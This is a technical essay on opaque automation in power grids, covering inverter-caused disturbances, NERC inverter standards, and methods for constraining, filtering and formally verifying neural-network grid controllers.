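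Human operators were also too slow. Spain uses shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, and operators connect them by hand. They had disconnected some in response to low voltage during earlier oscillations. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. Automatic switching might have helped, and a simple voltage threshold could have been enough to trigger it.

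Then plants began to disconnect. Spain lost 355 MW at 12:32:57, 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later, about 2,000 MW in 20 seconds. The losses included solar-thermal plants, which drive conventional generators with steam, as well as solar panels and wind farms. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further and more plants tripped. Many protection settings did not meet the applicable requirements or the grid's needs. Spain's upper operating limit of 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, was also close to the voltages at which plants disconnected.

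Two inverter manufacturers volunteered combined data from their devices, pv magazine reports, but gaps in the records still prevented the panel from finding the cause of some disconnections. In PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, the president of ENTSO-E said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. That fairly summarizes why voltage rose, but it leaves open whether each inverter that disconnected should have done so.

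### The rules that followed

In October 2023, FERC ordered NERC, in Order 901, to write mandatory standards for inverter-based plants. The standards must cover data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and performance (FERC, 2023). FERC set November 2026 as the final deadline.

Three of the resulting standards deal with performance:

| Standard | Main requirement | Status in late 2026 |
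|---|---|---|
| PRC-028-1 | Plants must record their behaviour during disturbances | Approved in 2025 |
| PRC-029-1 | Plants must ride through specified voltage and frequency disturbances | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| PRC-030-1 | Owners must analyse unexpected losses of output and correct the causes | In force since 1 October 2026 |

Industry voters rejected three drafts of the ride-through standard, which won 25, 35 and 53 per cent support, before passing the fourth with 78 per cent, according to a NERC working group's record. The standard took effect just over ten years after the Blue Cut fire. Owners can request exemptions, and NERC's *Statement on FERC July Open Meeting* says that FERC wants an assessment once the request period has closed.

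In February 2026 FERC approved the standards on data and models. Its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) distinguishes two checks. Model validation compares a simulation with measurements from the real equipment. Model verification compares the model's structure and parameter values with the plant's design documents and settings, and does not involve a mathematical proof. Planners must also compare their model of the wider grid with the grid's actual behaviour at least every 24 months.

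The dispute over these standards was about old plants. Studies of a whole region usually represent the voltage wave by a single magnitude and angle, so they don't show the kind of distortion that the inverters misread in 2016. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) models calculate the wave itself in very short steps. The new standard requires owners to supply EMT models when planners need them, but exempts existing plants if the manufacturer no longer supports a model for them. Six grid operators, including ERCOT and PJM, objected that they would have to obtain models of equipment they don't own or understand.

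NERC replied that an owner without the manufacturer's help would have to build a model by stressing the plant, which could endanger the grid. Planners could use generic models instead. FERC agreed and expected few plants to qualify. This seems a reasonable choice between bad options, but some inverters will keep their authority to disconnect even though nobody can supply an accurate model of when they will.

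The rules on planning and operational studies, which cover how these plants affect the grid, came last. *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (Henry, 2026) gives 4 November 2026 as the target for filing them with FERC. They came last for a practical reason, since planners cannot study a plant without data and a model, but the target date is still a decade after Blue Cut.

### A precedent for learned models

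Grid operators let inverter software act in milliseconds without first reading it or testing how thousands of copies would respond to the same fault. The software was deterministic, largely derived from physics and fairly narrow, but it still received authority before exhaustive study. A utility that rejects a learned model only because its engineers cannot inspect the calculation would be using a rule it has not applied to solar farms.

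Developers obtained a certificate, signed a connection agreement and added one plant at a time. Nobody weighed the risks of opaque control and decided to accept them. Losing any single plant was usually minor, and the N-1 rule already covered it. At Blue Cut, many plants responded to a fault in the same way at once, and when manufacturers replayed recordings of the fault, one inverter model measured the frequency incorrectly. The failure that PSRC warns of in identical copies of a neural network has already happened with ordinary code.

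The precedent only weakly supports putting one learned controller in charge of a transmission corridor. It is more relevant to small devices that each contain a copy of the same learned model, and there it is mostly a warning, because approving each device separately would miss the danger they pose together.

Sceptics can also overstate the harm. After the Blue Cut loss, frequency stayed well above the level that triggers automatic load shedding, and the Iberian blackout had many causes besides inverter settings. The slow repairs are better evidence for the sceptics' case. At least one manufacturer told NERC that about 40 per cent of its installed inverters would need major modification, or possibly replacement, to stop using momentary cessation below 90 per cent voltage. Some manufacturers had gone out of business. In other cases, engineers might have had to rebuild the laboratories where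 they had certified the equipment five years earlier.

Regulators specified what a plant must do during a fault, required recordings, and asked for models that match measurements. They did not require manufacturers to publish their code or operators to approve each inverter's actions, which happen too fast for that. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that NERC has completed most of its plan for reducing the risks from inverters, and that batteries, which also depend on inverter software, now provide rapid frequency support. Optimists could reasonably propose the same treatment for learned models, but it should start before those models are installed.

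### Secret code and unreadable weights

The difficulty with that proposal is that inverter software and neural networks are opaque for different reasons. Manufacturers keep inverter software secret from the grid operator, whereas even the people who trained a neural network may be unable, in principle or at least with present methods, to explain its output from its weights.

The inverter investigations depended on this difference. Manufacturers could find the routine that had tripped a plant, compare its threshold with the recorded waveform, and add a delay. After the Blue Cut fire, one manufacturer agreed to make its inverters wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency. Engineers could predict the effect of that change without testing every possible fault.

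Outsiders can explain much of this behaviour too, because the inverters connect to circuits that obey known laws. *Large Angle Deviation in Grid-Following IBRs Upon Grid Voltage Dip*, by researchers at the University of South Florida and the energy company RWE, offers a physical explanation of why inverters at Odessa detected large angle changes after a fault 200 miles away. The fault cut voltage on the 345-kilovolt network by about 30 per cent, and an angle change of, for example, 10 degrees was enough to trip an inverter.

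A simple circuit shows how a dip in voltage can shift the angle. Suppose an inverter holds its current I steady and in step with its own voltage, and sends it through a line to a strong grid at voltage E. The angle δ between the inverter's voltage and the grid's is given by:

sin δ = X × I / E

X is the line's reactance, the part of its impedance that comes from magnetic fields. If X × I is 0.4 and E is 1, both as fractions of normal voltage, the angle is about 24 degrees. If E drops to 0.7, the angle rises to about 35 degrees, and the 11-degree change would exceed a 10-degree threshold. An engineer can calculate this without the manufacturer's code, but must know the threshold exists to predict the trip.

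Access to the files would therefore help an auditor much more with an inverter than with a neural network. The auditor could find the instruction to trip after 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz in the inverter's code and question it, but a network's weights contain no such line.

For a planner who has only a sealed model, inverter software and a neural network are similar. In both cases the planner supplies voltages, observes the response and hopes that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. A frozen neural network even has an advantage, because its developer can give the planner an exact copy of what will run in the field. A manufacturer's sealed inverter model may be only an approximation or contain outdated settings.

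A commercial developer might refuse to share that copy for the same reason that inverter manufacturers hide their code, leaving the planner with both kinds of opacity. The exemption for unsupported plants suggests what could happen if the developer closed. A utility that held the weights could keep running the network, but it might have no practical way to correct the network without the training data, the simulator and people who knew how to use them.

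## Building physics and limits into a learned model

Engineers can add circuit laws and equipment limits to a learned model in a form they can read and change, even though they cannot look up a trip threshold in a neural network's weights. The resulting guarantee depends on where they add these laws and limits. A physics-informed model has physical equations in its training or structure, which may make violations rarer without preventing them all, while a constraint-enforcing model has a step that makes its outputs satisfy stated limits.

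Much of this research deals with optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand while keeping every generator, line and voltage within its limits. Researchers measure the size of a test grid in buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

An example with two generators at a single bus shows how the methods work. Demand is 100 MW. Generator 1 can produce up to 60 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and generator 2 up to 80 MW at $50.

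### Penalties in training

The weakest method changes only the score that training tries to reduce, known as the loss:

loss = data error + weight × violation of the power flow equations

The data error measures how far the network's outputs are from a conventional solver's answers. The violation is usually a squared mismatch. If the network outputs 58 and 39 MW and misses demand by 3 MW, the violation is 9. Training makes such misses smaller and rarer, but the penalty applies only during training, so the finished network can still produce them.

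Some designers replace the data error with the cost of generation, so they need no solved examples. With a fixed penalty weight w, training then favours a small shortfall. Leaving s megawatts of demand unmet saves 50s dollars an hour at generator 2 and adds a penalty of w × s², so the loss is lowest at s = 25/w, which is above zero for any finite weight. A weight of 10 leaves 2.5 MW unmet, and raising it to 100 reduces the shortfall to 0.25 MW.

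In *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a network that relied only on penalties, whose weights rose during training. On an 89-bus grid, its answers appeared to cost 44 per cent less than the true optimum because they violated almost all of the power flow equations.

The reward in reinforcement learning can include similar penalties. Huang, Chen and Vaiman (2022), in *Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control*, describe a load-shedding controller that lost 1,000 points if any voltage was still below 95 per cent of normal four seconds after a fault. They also built voltage requirements into a trainable mask on the controller's actions, which made training about three times as efficient.

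"Physics" can also mean a learned prediction. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, present a controller that relieves overloads by switching lines and rearranging connections inside substations. It acts only when the most heavily loaded line passes a threshold. A second network, trained on simulated outcomes, then predicts how heavily loaded the worst line would be after each possible action. The controller keeps the actions with the lowest predictions, 512 out of 73,357 on the largest grid, and multiplies its preference for each by a factor that, in its simplest form, is:

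factor = exp(−predicted loading / τ)

If τ is 0.1, an action predicted to leave the worst line at 90 per cent of its limit gets a factor about seven times as large as one predicted to leave it at 110 per cent. The second action is still possible, and if the predictions rank the two actions wrongly, the factor favours the worse one. The weighting, which Dogoulis and Cordy say "encodes the system's physics", therefore does not guarantee safety.

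The controller kept a 14-substation grid running throughout five unseen test weeks. On a version of a 118-bus grid with simulated attacks on lines, it lasted an average of 435 of the 2,017 five-minute steps, or about a day and a half. Ordinary reinforcement learning lasted 113 steps. A specialised controller that combined learning with safety rules lasted 718, but took two and a half times as long to make each decision.

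### Completion and correction

Completion prevents one kind of violation, a failure to satisfy the equations. *DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) has the network output only some of the unknowns, then calculates the rest from the equations. The example has two unknowns and one equation, so the network outputs only generator 1's power. If it proposes 70 MW, completion assigns the remaining 30 MW to generator 2. The total is right even if the network is badly trained.

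On a real grid, the learned model typically sets the generators' power and voltage, and a conventional power flow solver calculates the remaining voltages and the flows. Designers leave one generator's power for the solver to calculate, because that generator has to cover line losses, which depend on the flows.

Completion satisfies the equations but not necessarily the limits, and 70 MW is 10 MW too much for generator 1. DC3 therefore adds a correction. It squares the excess, finds which way to move generator 1 to shrink it, takes a step in that direction and adjusts generator 2 to keep the total at 100. With a step size of 0.25, each step halves the excess:

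| Step | Generator 1 (MW) | Generator 2 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | 65 | 35 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 61.25 | 38.75 |
| 4 | 60.63 | 39.38 |
| 5 | 60.31 | 39.69 |

The correction ends at 60 and 40 if it runs long enough. After five steps, the number Donti and colleagues used for power flow, generator 1 would still be 0.31 MW over its limit. A designer could allow for this by setting the software limit slightly below the real one.

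Projection moves the model's answer directly to the nearest permitted one, which here is also 60 and 40. It leaves no excess, but on a large grid it requires solving another optimisation problem every time.

*Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) describes a quicker method that starts from an answer known to be safe. Suppose that answer is 50 and 50, and the network proposes 70 and 30. The software tests the halfway point, 60 and 40, and accepts it. It then tests 65 and 35 and rejects it. It keeps halving the gap between the last accepted point and the last rejected one, moving closer to the limit. Unlike DC3's correction, which approaches the limit from outside, this search always has an acceptable answer available, so a controller can stop it at any moment.

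None of these methods helps if no permitted answer exists. The two generators can produce at most 140 MW together, so if demand is 150 MW, another control has to bring in more power or disconnect customers.

### Why alternating current makes this harder

The example is easy because its equation and limits are linear. This makes the permitted set convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted answers contains only permitted answers. Alternating-current (AC) power flow lacks this property.

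Suppose a generator held at normal voltage supplies a distant load through one line. If the line has no resistance and the load draws no reactive power, the power that arrives is:

P = V × √(1 − V²) / X

V is the voltage at the load as a fraction of normal, and X is the line's reactance. Let X be 0.5, in units where a P of 1 means 100 MW. The line then delivers 96 MW if V is 0.8, and also if V is 0.6. Halfway between them, at 0.7, it delivers almost 100 MW. Two voltages therefore satisfy the equation for a 96 MW load, but the voltages between them do not. (Real voltage limits would rule out both, but the equations are curved within the limits too.)

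The line can deliver no more than 100 MW at any voltage. If the load is 105 MW, completion has no solution to find.

Correction can also fail. It adjusts the answer in small steps that reduce the total violation. When the limits are linear, these steps lead to a permitted answer if there is one. With AC power flow, they can stop at a point where any small change increases the total violation, even though a permitted answer exists elsewhere. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This is true even for grids without loops, according to a result cited in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026).

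Donti and colleagues' guarantee that their correction converges covers only linear constraints. For AC power flow, where the constraints are nonlinear, they rely on training to produce answers that nearly satisfy the constraints before correction. On a 57-bus grid, the solutions to 97 of 100 test cases cost an average of 0.22 per cent more than the optimum. The other three appeared to cost up to 5.5 per cent less than the optimum because they slightly violated the constraints.

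### Results on test grids

Zhang and colleagues made completion faster, and kept penalties during training to discourage broken limits. Their network has no correction step. Its answers satisfied every power flow equation to within a small tolerance, but not every limit:

| Buses | Equations broken with penalties alone | Limits broken with completion | Cost above optimum with completion |
|---|---|---|---|
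| 57 | 86 of 114 | 0 | 0.03% |
| 89 | 177 of 178 | 2.23 | 0.23% |
| 118 | 141 of 236 | 0.002 | 0.06% |
| 189 | 312 of 378 | 0.0075 | 1.48% |

Zhang and colleagues rate methods like theirs as "strong" on constraint satisfaction, which is fair for the equations but generous for the limits on the 89-bus grid. DC3 broke an average of 4.17 limits per test case there, even with its added correction. On the 189-bus grid, DC3 needed more memory than the graphics processor had.

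The network solved the 189-bus test set about 1,244 times as fast as a conventional solver. But the conventional solver took only about 400 seconds for 2,000 cases, or a fifth of a second each, and dispatch software has minutes to find a solution. On a grid of this size, the extra speed matters mainly for examining thousands of possible conditions.

The test conditions were also mild. Demand at each bus of the 189-bus grid varied by no more than 10 per cent from its usual value. Zhang and colleagues leave changes in the network's connections to future work, but a transmission operator needs answers that still hold after the loss of a line.

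Skipping completion makes a network much faster but less faithful to the physics. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks on a 793-bus grid. One left the final calculation to a power flow solver and was 140 times as fast as conventional optimisation. The other predicted every voltage directly and was about 60,000 times as fast. Both came within 3 per cent of the optimal cost. But the directly predicted voltages implied the wrong demand at individual buses, with an average error of about 10 per cent for active power. The total for the grid was within 1 per cent because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

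Correction becomes slow when it has to handle many limits at once. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026) reports that on a 118-bus grid, a correction that included all 372 line-flow limits needed more than 100 rounds to reach an acceptable answer. Including only the limits most at risk of being exceeded, about 22 per round, gave similar results in far fewer rounds. This is reasonable because most lines are far below their limits at any given moment, but the software must detect when a line it left out becomes overloaded.

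### Safety filters

Optimal power flow produces a set of outputs for a steady grid. After a disturbance, frequency and voltage keep changing, and a command that is acceptable now may lead to a violation seconds later. A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the equipment and changes it only if necessary.

Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive within the limit and zero at the limit. The filter allows only commands that satisfy:

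rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

If frequency must not fall below 59.5 Hz, h can be the frequency minus 59.5 Hz. With α at 0.5 per second, frequency may fall by at most 0.2 Hz per second at 59.9 Hz, by at most 0.05 Hz per second at 59.6 Hz, and not at all at 59.5 Hz.

Suppose frequency on a grid falls by 0.05 Hz a second for every 100 MW of shortage. Frequency is at 59.6 Hz, the grid is 300 MW short, and a learned controller orders 120 MW from a battery. That would leave a shortage of 180 MW, and frequency would fall by 0.09 Hz a second, which is too fast. The filter raises the order to 200 MW, the smallest change that satisfies the rule. It would have left an order of 250 MW unchanged.

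If the battery can supply only 150 MW, no available command satisfies the rule and the guarantee no longer holds. In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) encountered this limit in simulation. They put a filter around conventional generator controls, though the method would also accept a learned controller. On a four-generator grid, the filter kept all the monitored voltages and frequencies within limits during a rise in demand that otherwise caused a voltage violation. When a generator tripped, the filter only reduced the size of the frequency violation, because the remaining controls could not prevent it.

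They also raised demand on a simulated 39-bus grid by 20 per cent over two seconds. The grid collapsed without the filter and survived with it, although some voltages went outside their limits. The filter monitored voltage at only seven buses. It could not protect buses without generators, because they had no equipment of their own for it to adjust, and it excluded buses whose voltage was out of range from the start.

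This kind of filter needs measurements from across the grid. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) presents an approximate version that each inverter can run using only its own estimates of frequency and its rate of change. This version therefore keeps working if communication fails, as a governor does.

*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) points out that the second estimate is sensitive to noise. If two readings a fiftieth of a second apart differ by 0.001 Hz because of noise alone, the inverter calculates a change of 0.05 Hz a second, which is the whole allowance at 59.6 Hz. Smoothing the readings reduces the noise but delays the filter's response. The same paper suggests using filters to check commands from automatic generation control, so that they do not overload a line while correcting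 frequency. That job is slower, so there is more time to smooth the measurements.

### What is left to learn

If a filter excludes every unsafe command, the learned model still chooses among the safe ones. In the two-generator example, generator 1 can run at 20 to 60 MW when demand is 100 MW. Meeting that demand costs $3,200 an hour with generator 1 at 60 MW and $4,400 with it at 20 MW. A poor model could therefore waste up to $1,200 an hour, but it could not overload a generator.

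In a building simulation that Donti presented, a trained network whose commands passed through a projection used 24 per cent less heating energy than the existing controller, with similar comfort.

The range of allowed generator outputs narrows as the grid comes under stress. At a demand of 135 MW, generator 1 has to produce between 55 and 60 MW, and at 140 MW it has to produce exactly 60 MW. In the second case the filter alone determines the action, so engineers would have to study it as thoroughly as a remedial action scheme, even if they trusted the learned model.

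This supports the optimists' case, because a filter is ordinary code derived from physics, which engineers know how to study. It also limits what they can claim for the learned model. The model saves money in normal conditions but contributes little in an emergency, unless many safe actions exist and some are much better than others, as when choosing which customers to disconnect.

### When the filter's model is wrong

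A filter predicts the effect of a command from its own model of the grid, so its guarantee holds only where that model is accurate. If hot weather has cut generator 1's real limit to 55 MW but the software still uses 60 MW, the corrected command will overload the generator and the filter will report it as safe. PNNL found errors of this kind in the planning models it used for the Jim Bridger scheme.

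Some errors do limited harm. In the battery example, the filter allows a shortage of 100 MW at 59.6 Hz and none at the 59.5 Hz limit. Suppose it underestimates the shortage by 50 MW because some rooftop solar has tripped undetected. At 59.5 Hz it calculates that supply matches demand, but the grid is still 50 MW short, so frequency keeps falling. Below the limit, the rule requires a surplus that grows as frequency falls further. At 59.45 Hz the required surplus is 50 MW, which cancels the error, and frequency settles there, 0.05 Hz below the limit, if the battery has enough power.

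Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese derive such bounds for their filter, accounting also for its delay and for changes in demand. An engineer can use a bound to set the filter's limit stricter than the real one. The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of how large the measurement and model errors can be.

Errors in the structure of the model are harder to allow for. The simplified model behind Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese's filter assumes that inverters stay synchronised with the grid, which some inverters near Odessa failed to do in 2021. The researchers also test the filter on a detailed model that includes synchronisation, which is the right kind of check, but their mathematical bounds are derived from the simplified model.

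The sudden loss of a generator can also make a grid model wrong. When Albustami and colleagues simulated such a loss, they gave the filter a new model at the moment the generator tripped. On a real grid, the filter would need measurements or a signal to detect the loss, and until then its model would still include the lost generator. Conventional protection would still have to cover that interval.

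Once engineers find an error in a filter's model, they can correct it without retraining the network, for example by changing generator 1's limit from 60 to 55 MW.

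## Proving what a trained network will do

Verification tries to prove, before a model goes into service, that its output stays within stated bounds for every input in a stated range, whereas a safety filter catches a bad command as it happens. Sceptics object that no known law connects a network's tested cases with its untested ones, and verification is the optimists' main answer. It is possible because a trained network is a formula, and software can reason about a formula without trying every input.

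### Searching for the worst case

A verifier is a program that treats the question as an optimisation problem. Suppose a network sets generator outputs from customers' demand, and one line can carry 100 MW. Engineers first state a range, for example demand at every bus between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal value. The verifier then looks for:

worst violation = the largest value of (line flow − 100) for any demand in the range

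If the answer is zero or below, no demand in the range overloads the line. If it is 4, the verifier can return a counterexample, a demand that causes a 4 MW overload.

The difficulty lies in the network's cut-offs. Most networks in this research use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If z is the sum that reaches a unit, its output is y = max(0, z). Within the stated range, z lies somewhere between a lower bound L and an upper bound U. If L is above zero, y always equals z, and if U is below zero, y is always zero. If L is negative and U is positive, the unit could be on or off, and an exact encoding needs an extra variable b that must be either 0 or 1:

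- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ z − L(1 − b)
- y ≤ U·b

When b is 1, the conditions reduce to y ≥ z and y ≤ z, so y equals z. When b is 0, they include y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0, so y is zero. Every condition is linear, so ordinary optimisation software can handle the whole network and find the exact maximum.

The variable b makes the problem slow to solve because each undecided unit doubles the number of on-off combinations, so 10 units have 1,024 and 300 units have about 2 × 10^90. The software avoids checking most of them by first letting b take fractional values. If even this looser problem contains no violation, the software can discard a whole group of combinations at once.

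How much the software can discard depends on how tight L and U are. If z is 0 for some unit, the true output is also 0. With L at −1 and U at 1, setting b to a half allows y to be as high as 0.5. With L at −100 and U at 100, y can reach 50. These errors grow from layer to layer, so the software has to examine far more combinations.

Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so some networks will be too hard for any known method. Designers can make the problem easier by keeping networks small. *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies* (2026) calls formal verification "a primary barrier to grid deployment" and argues for networks no wider than the task needs.

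### Fast bounds

A quicker method settles for bounds that are certain to contain the output but may be too wide. Take a function made from two units, with x between 0 and 2:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The first term lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1. Bounding them separately gives f a range of −1 to 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because f equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. The separate bounds are too wide because they combine the lowest value of one term, at x = 0, with the highest value of the other, at x = 2.

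CROWN, a widely used bounding method, preserves each unit's dependence on x by enclosing the unit between straight lines. On this range, ReLU(x) equals x. ReLU(x − 1) is at most x/2, so f is at least x − x/2, which is never negative. ReLU(x − 1) is also at least α(x − 1) for any slope α between 0 and 1, so f is at most x − α(x − 1). This upper bound is 2 when α is 0 and falls to exactly 1, the true maximum, when α is 1. CROWN sets its slopes by a simple rule, and a refinement called α-CROWN searches for better ones.

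In a large network, some slack remains no matter which slopes the verifier uses. The verifier can then split the problem, here into x below 1 and x above 1, so that each unit is definitely on or off in each part. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that combines bounding with splitting and processes tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

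A verifier that keeps splitting will settle any question given enough time, but one that only computes bounds may return "unknown". If engineers needed f to stay below 1.5, the range of −1 to 2 would not show whether it does, although the requirement is met.

### From nine buses to 793

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) published what they believe were the first such proofs for power systems, using the exact encoding on grids of 9, 14 and 162 buses. Their networks classified operating conditions as safe or unsafe based on the N-1 rule and whether small oscillations die away. The verifier started from a known condition, let every input vary slightly, and either proved that the classification could not change or found a case where it did.

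A changed classification is not always a mistake, because the real boundary between safe and unsafe may run through the range. The researchers therefore had to compute the true answer for each case they found. On the 9-bus grid, adding the cases the network had actually misclassified to the training data improved both its accuracy and its resistance to small changes in input.

Exact methods became very slow once the problem included alternating-current (AC) power flow. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) mentions earlier calculations that took up to five hours on small systems. Its own tests used DC optimal power flow, a linear simplification that ignores reactive power and differences in voltage magnitude. In those tests, a verifier running on a graphics processor could be more than 100 times as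 fast as Gurobi, a leading commercial optimiser.

They also found a way to check every limit in one run. The smaller of two numbers can be written with a single ReLU:

min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y)

If two lines have 8 and 3 MW to spare, this gives 8 − 5, or 3 MW. Extra layers of such units reduce the margins of hundreds of lines to the smallest one, and the verifier only has to prove that this smallest margin never falls below zero. Chevalier and colleagues also included the N-1 rule in the problem, so the search varies both the demand and which line is lost.

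In October 2025, Giraud and colleagues extended the work to AC optimal power flow on grids of up to 793 buses by training networks to be easier to verify. An ordinary penalty counts violations only at the training examples. CROWN's bounds cover the whole input range and are formulas that depend on the network's weights, so training can adjust the weights to tighten them. On the largest grid, this increased the training time for the network that predicts every voltage from 20 hours to 28.

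The verifier then had 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 on the two larger ones to prove the lowest ceiling it could. The table compares that ceiling with the worst voltage violation in 5,000 test cases, where 1 is normal voltage:

| Buses | Ordinary training: worst in tests | Ordinary training: proved ceiling | Worst-case training: worst in tests | Worst-case training: proved ceiling |
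|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The figure of 53 times normal voltage reflects bounds too loose for the verifier to prove a smaller maximum in the time allowed, not a realistic danger. The true worst case for that network is between 0.01 and 53, a range too wide to be useful to an operator. Worst-case training narrowed the range to between 0.05 and 0.35, but an engineer who looked only at the test results would have chosen the network trained without it.

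A ceiling of 0.35 is still far too high. Albustami and colleagues give the usual voltage band as 0.95 to 1.05, so a bus could be outside the band by more than three times the band's width. Giraud and colleagues computed a ceiling for each kind of limit, which is what they mean when they write that they verified "all operational constraints". Few of these ceilings reached zero. The ceiling for line overloads reached zero on the 57-bus grid, but on the 793-bus grid it fell from 38.33 to 2.12.

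Giraud and colleagues' results also show that verification conflicts with completion, the method that leaves the final calculation to a power flow solver. A solver repeats its steps until the answer settles, so it has no fixed formula to bound, and they could not verify line flows for the network that used a solver. They could verify line flows for the network that predicted every voltage directly, but on the 793-bus grid, worst-case training raised that network's average error in active power at individual loads from 10.5 to 15.1 per cent.

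### The tools in 2026

Verification tools compete every year on a common set of problems. The July 2026 round, reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), included 69 questions about networks for AC optimal power flow. Each question was whether violations stayed within a tolerance as demand varied around a known condition. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 68 of them, proving that violations stayed within the tolerance in 62 and finding counterexamples in six.

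Those six are good evidence for verification. The researchers who set the questions had tuned them so that a simple automated search found no violations, and an engineer who relied on that search would have accepted all six networks' behaviour.

On a group of image classifiers, 2,994 of 60,000 questions were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. Yet α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about an image network with 138 million parameters. Whether a proof is possible therefore depends not only on the network's size but also on the width of the range and the number of undecided units.

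Verifiers also make mistakes. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN gave 3,164 correct answers and one wrong one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote much of the code. The organisers can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so some errors may have gone unnoticed. In the longer term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as already happens with proofs about ordinary code.

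Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers' proofs apply to exact arithmetic, but processors round at every step. Ladner and colleagues note that a case very close to a limit may pass or fail depending on how the computer does the arithmetic. Engineers can allow for this with a margin, for example by proving that a flow stays below 99 MW when the limit is 100 MW.

### Proofs about a grid in motion

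Optimal power flow describes a steady grid, but a proof about a closed loop has to cover a sequence of actions. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible grid states, computes a larger set that is certain to contain every state the grid could be in a moment later, and repeats the process from there. Each step adds some states that the grid could not actually reach. If the set grew by 10 per cent a step, it would be about 117 times as wide after 50 steps. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of automated drug dosing, notes that compounding errors limit this kind of proof to a finite period.

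Albustami and colleagues used reachability analysis to verify their safety filter together with the generator controls, on the four-generator and 39-bus grids, for a range of forecast errors. Earlier proofs of this type had covered grids of up to about 30 buses and had not included a safety filter. The new proofs hold only while equipment responds smoothly, and they leave out hard limits, switching and dead bands, which are ranges where a control does not respond. The guarantee would therefore no longer hold if a generator reached its limit or a relay opened a line, and blackouts develop through events like these.

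A Lyapunov function avoids the growing slack. It assigns each state a number that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If every step lowers the number, the grid must eventually settle. Li and colleagues explain how to combine the controller, the grid model and the Lyapunov function into one formula, so that a verifier only has to prove that the number falls throughout the stated range.

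That proof can still require a lot of computation. *Hyperlyve* (2026) shows that checking a common type of neural Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026), which deals with railway power supplies, checks a finite mesh of points and uses a limit on how fast the condition can change to cover the space between them. If the condition holds with a margin of 0.3 at one point and can change by no more than 10 per unit of distance, it holds everywhere within 0.03 of that point.

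The largest result so far, from Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, relies on a special property of the system called monotonicity, which means that raising any state or input never lowers a later state. If the highest corner of a box of states leads somewhere safe, so does every other state in the box. They used this to certify a model with the layout of a 13,659-bus grid in about 13 minutes, with 13,666 simulator runs.

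The distance relay allows a similar shortcut, because impedance rises steadily with distance. But Alavi and colleagues' grid model includes only one angle for each bus and omits generator speeds and voltages. Real generators swing past their resting point and back, which a simple monotone model cannot reproduce. Alavi and colleagues' result is encouraging about scale, but it does not certify a 13,659-bus grid with its generators and controls.

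### Can a proof replace exhaustive study?

A proof covers more than anything engineers did for legacy automation. Albustami and colleagues complain that operators validate controls by simulating "a handful of contingency scenarios", which understates the coverage of schemes such as Jim Bridger, whose design covers more than 22,000 separate combinations of grid states and failures. But each combination has its own range of possible flows, and a proof would also cover every flow in that range.

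As with the North Sea wind hub, however, a proof about a network's outputs does not show that the network predicts the grid's behavior correctly. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) describes a search for inputs where a network predicts values within limits but the AC power flow equations give a violation. A proof about the predictions alone would miss all of these cases. Giraud and colleagues' voltage ceilings have this weakness, because a grid that serves the actual demand would settle at voltages different from the predicted ones. Verification is more convincing when the formula includes the power flow equations, although the data in those equations then limit its accuracy.

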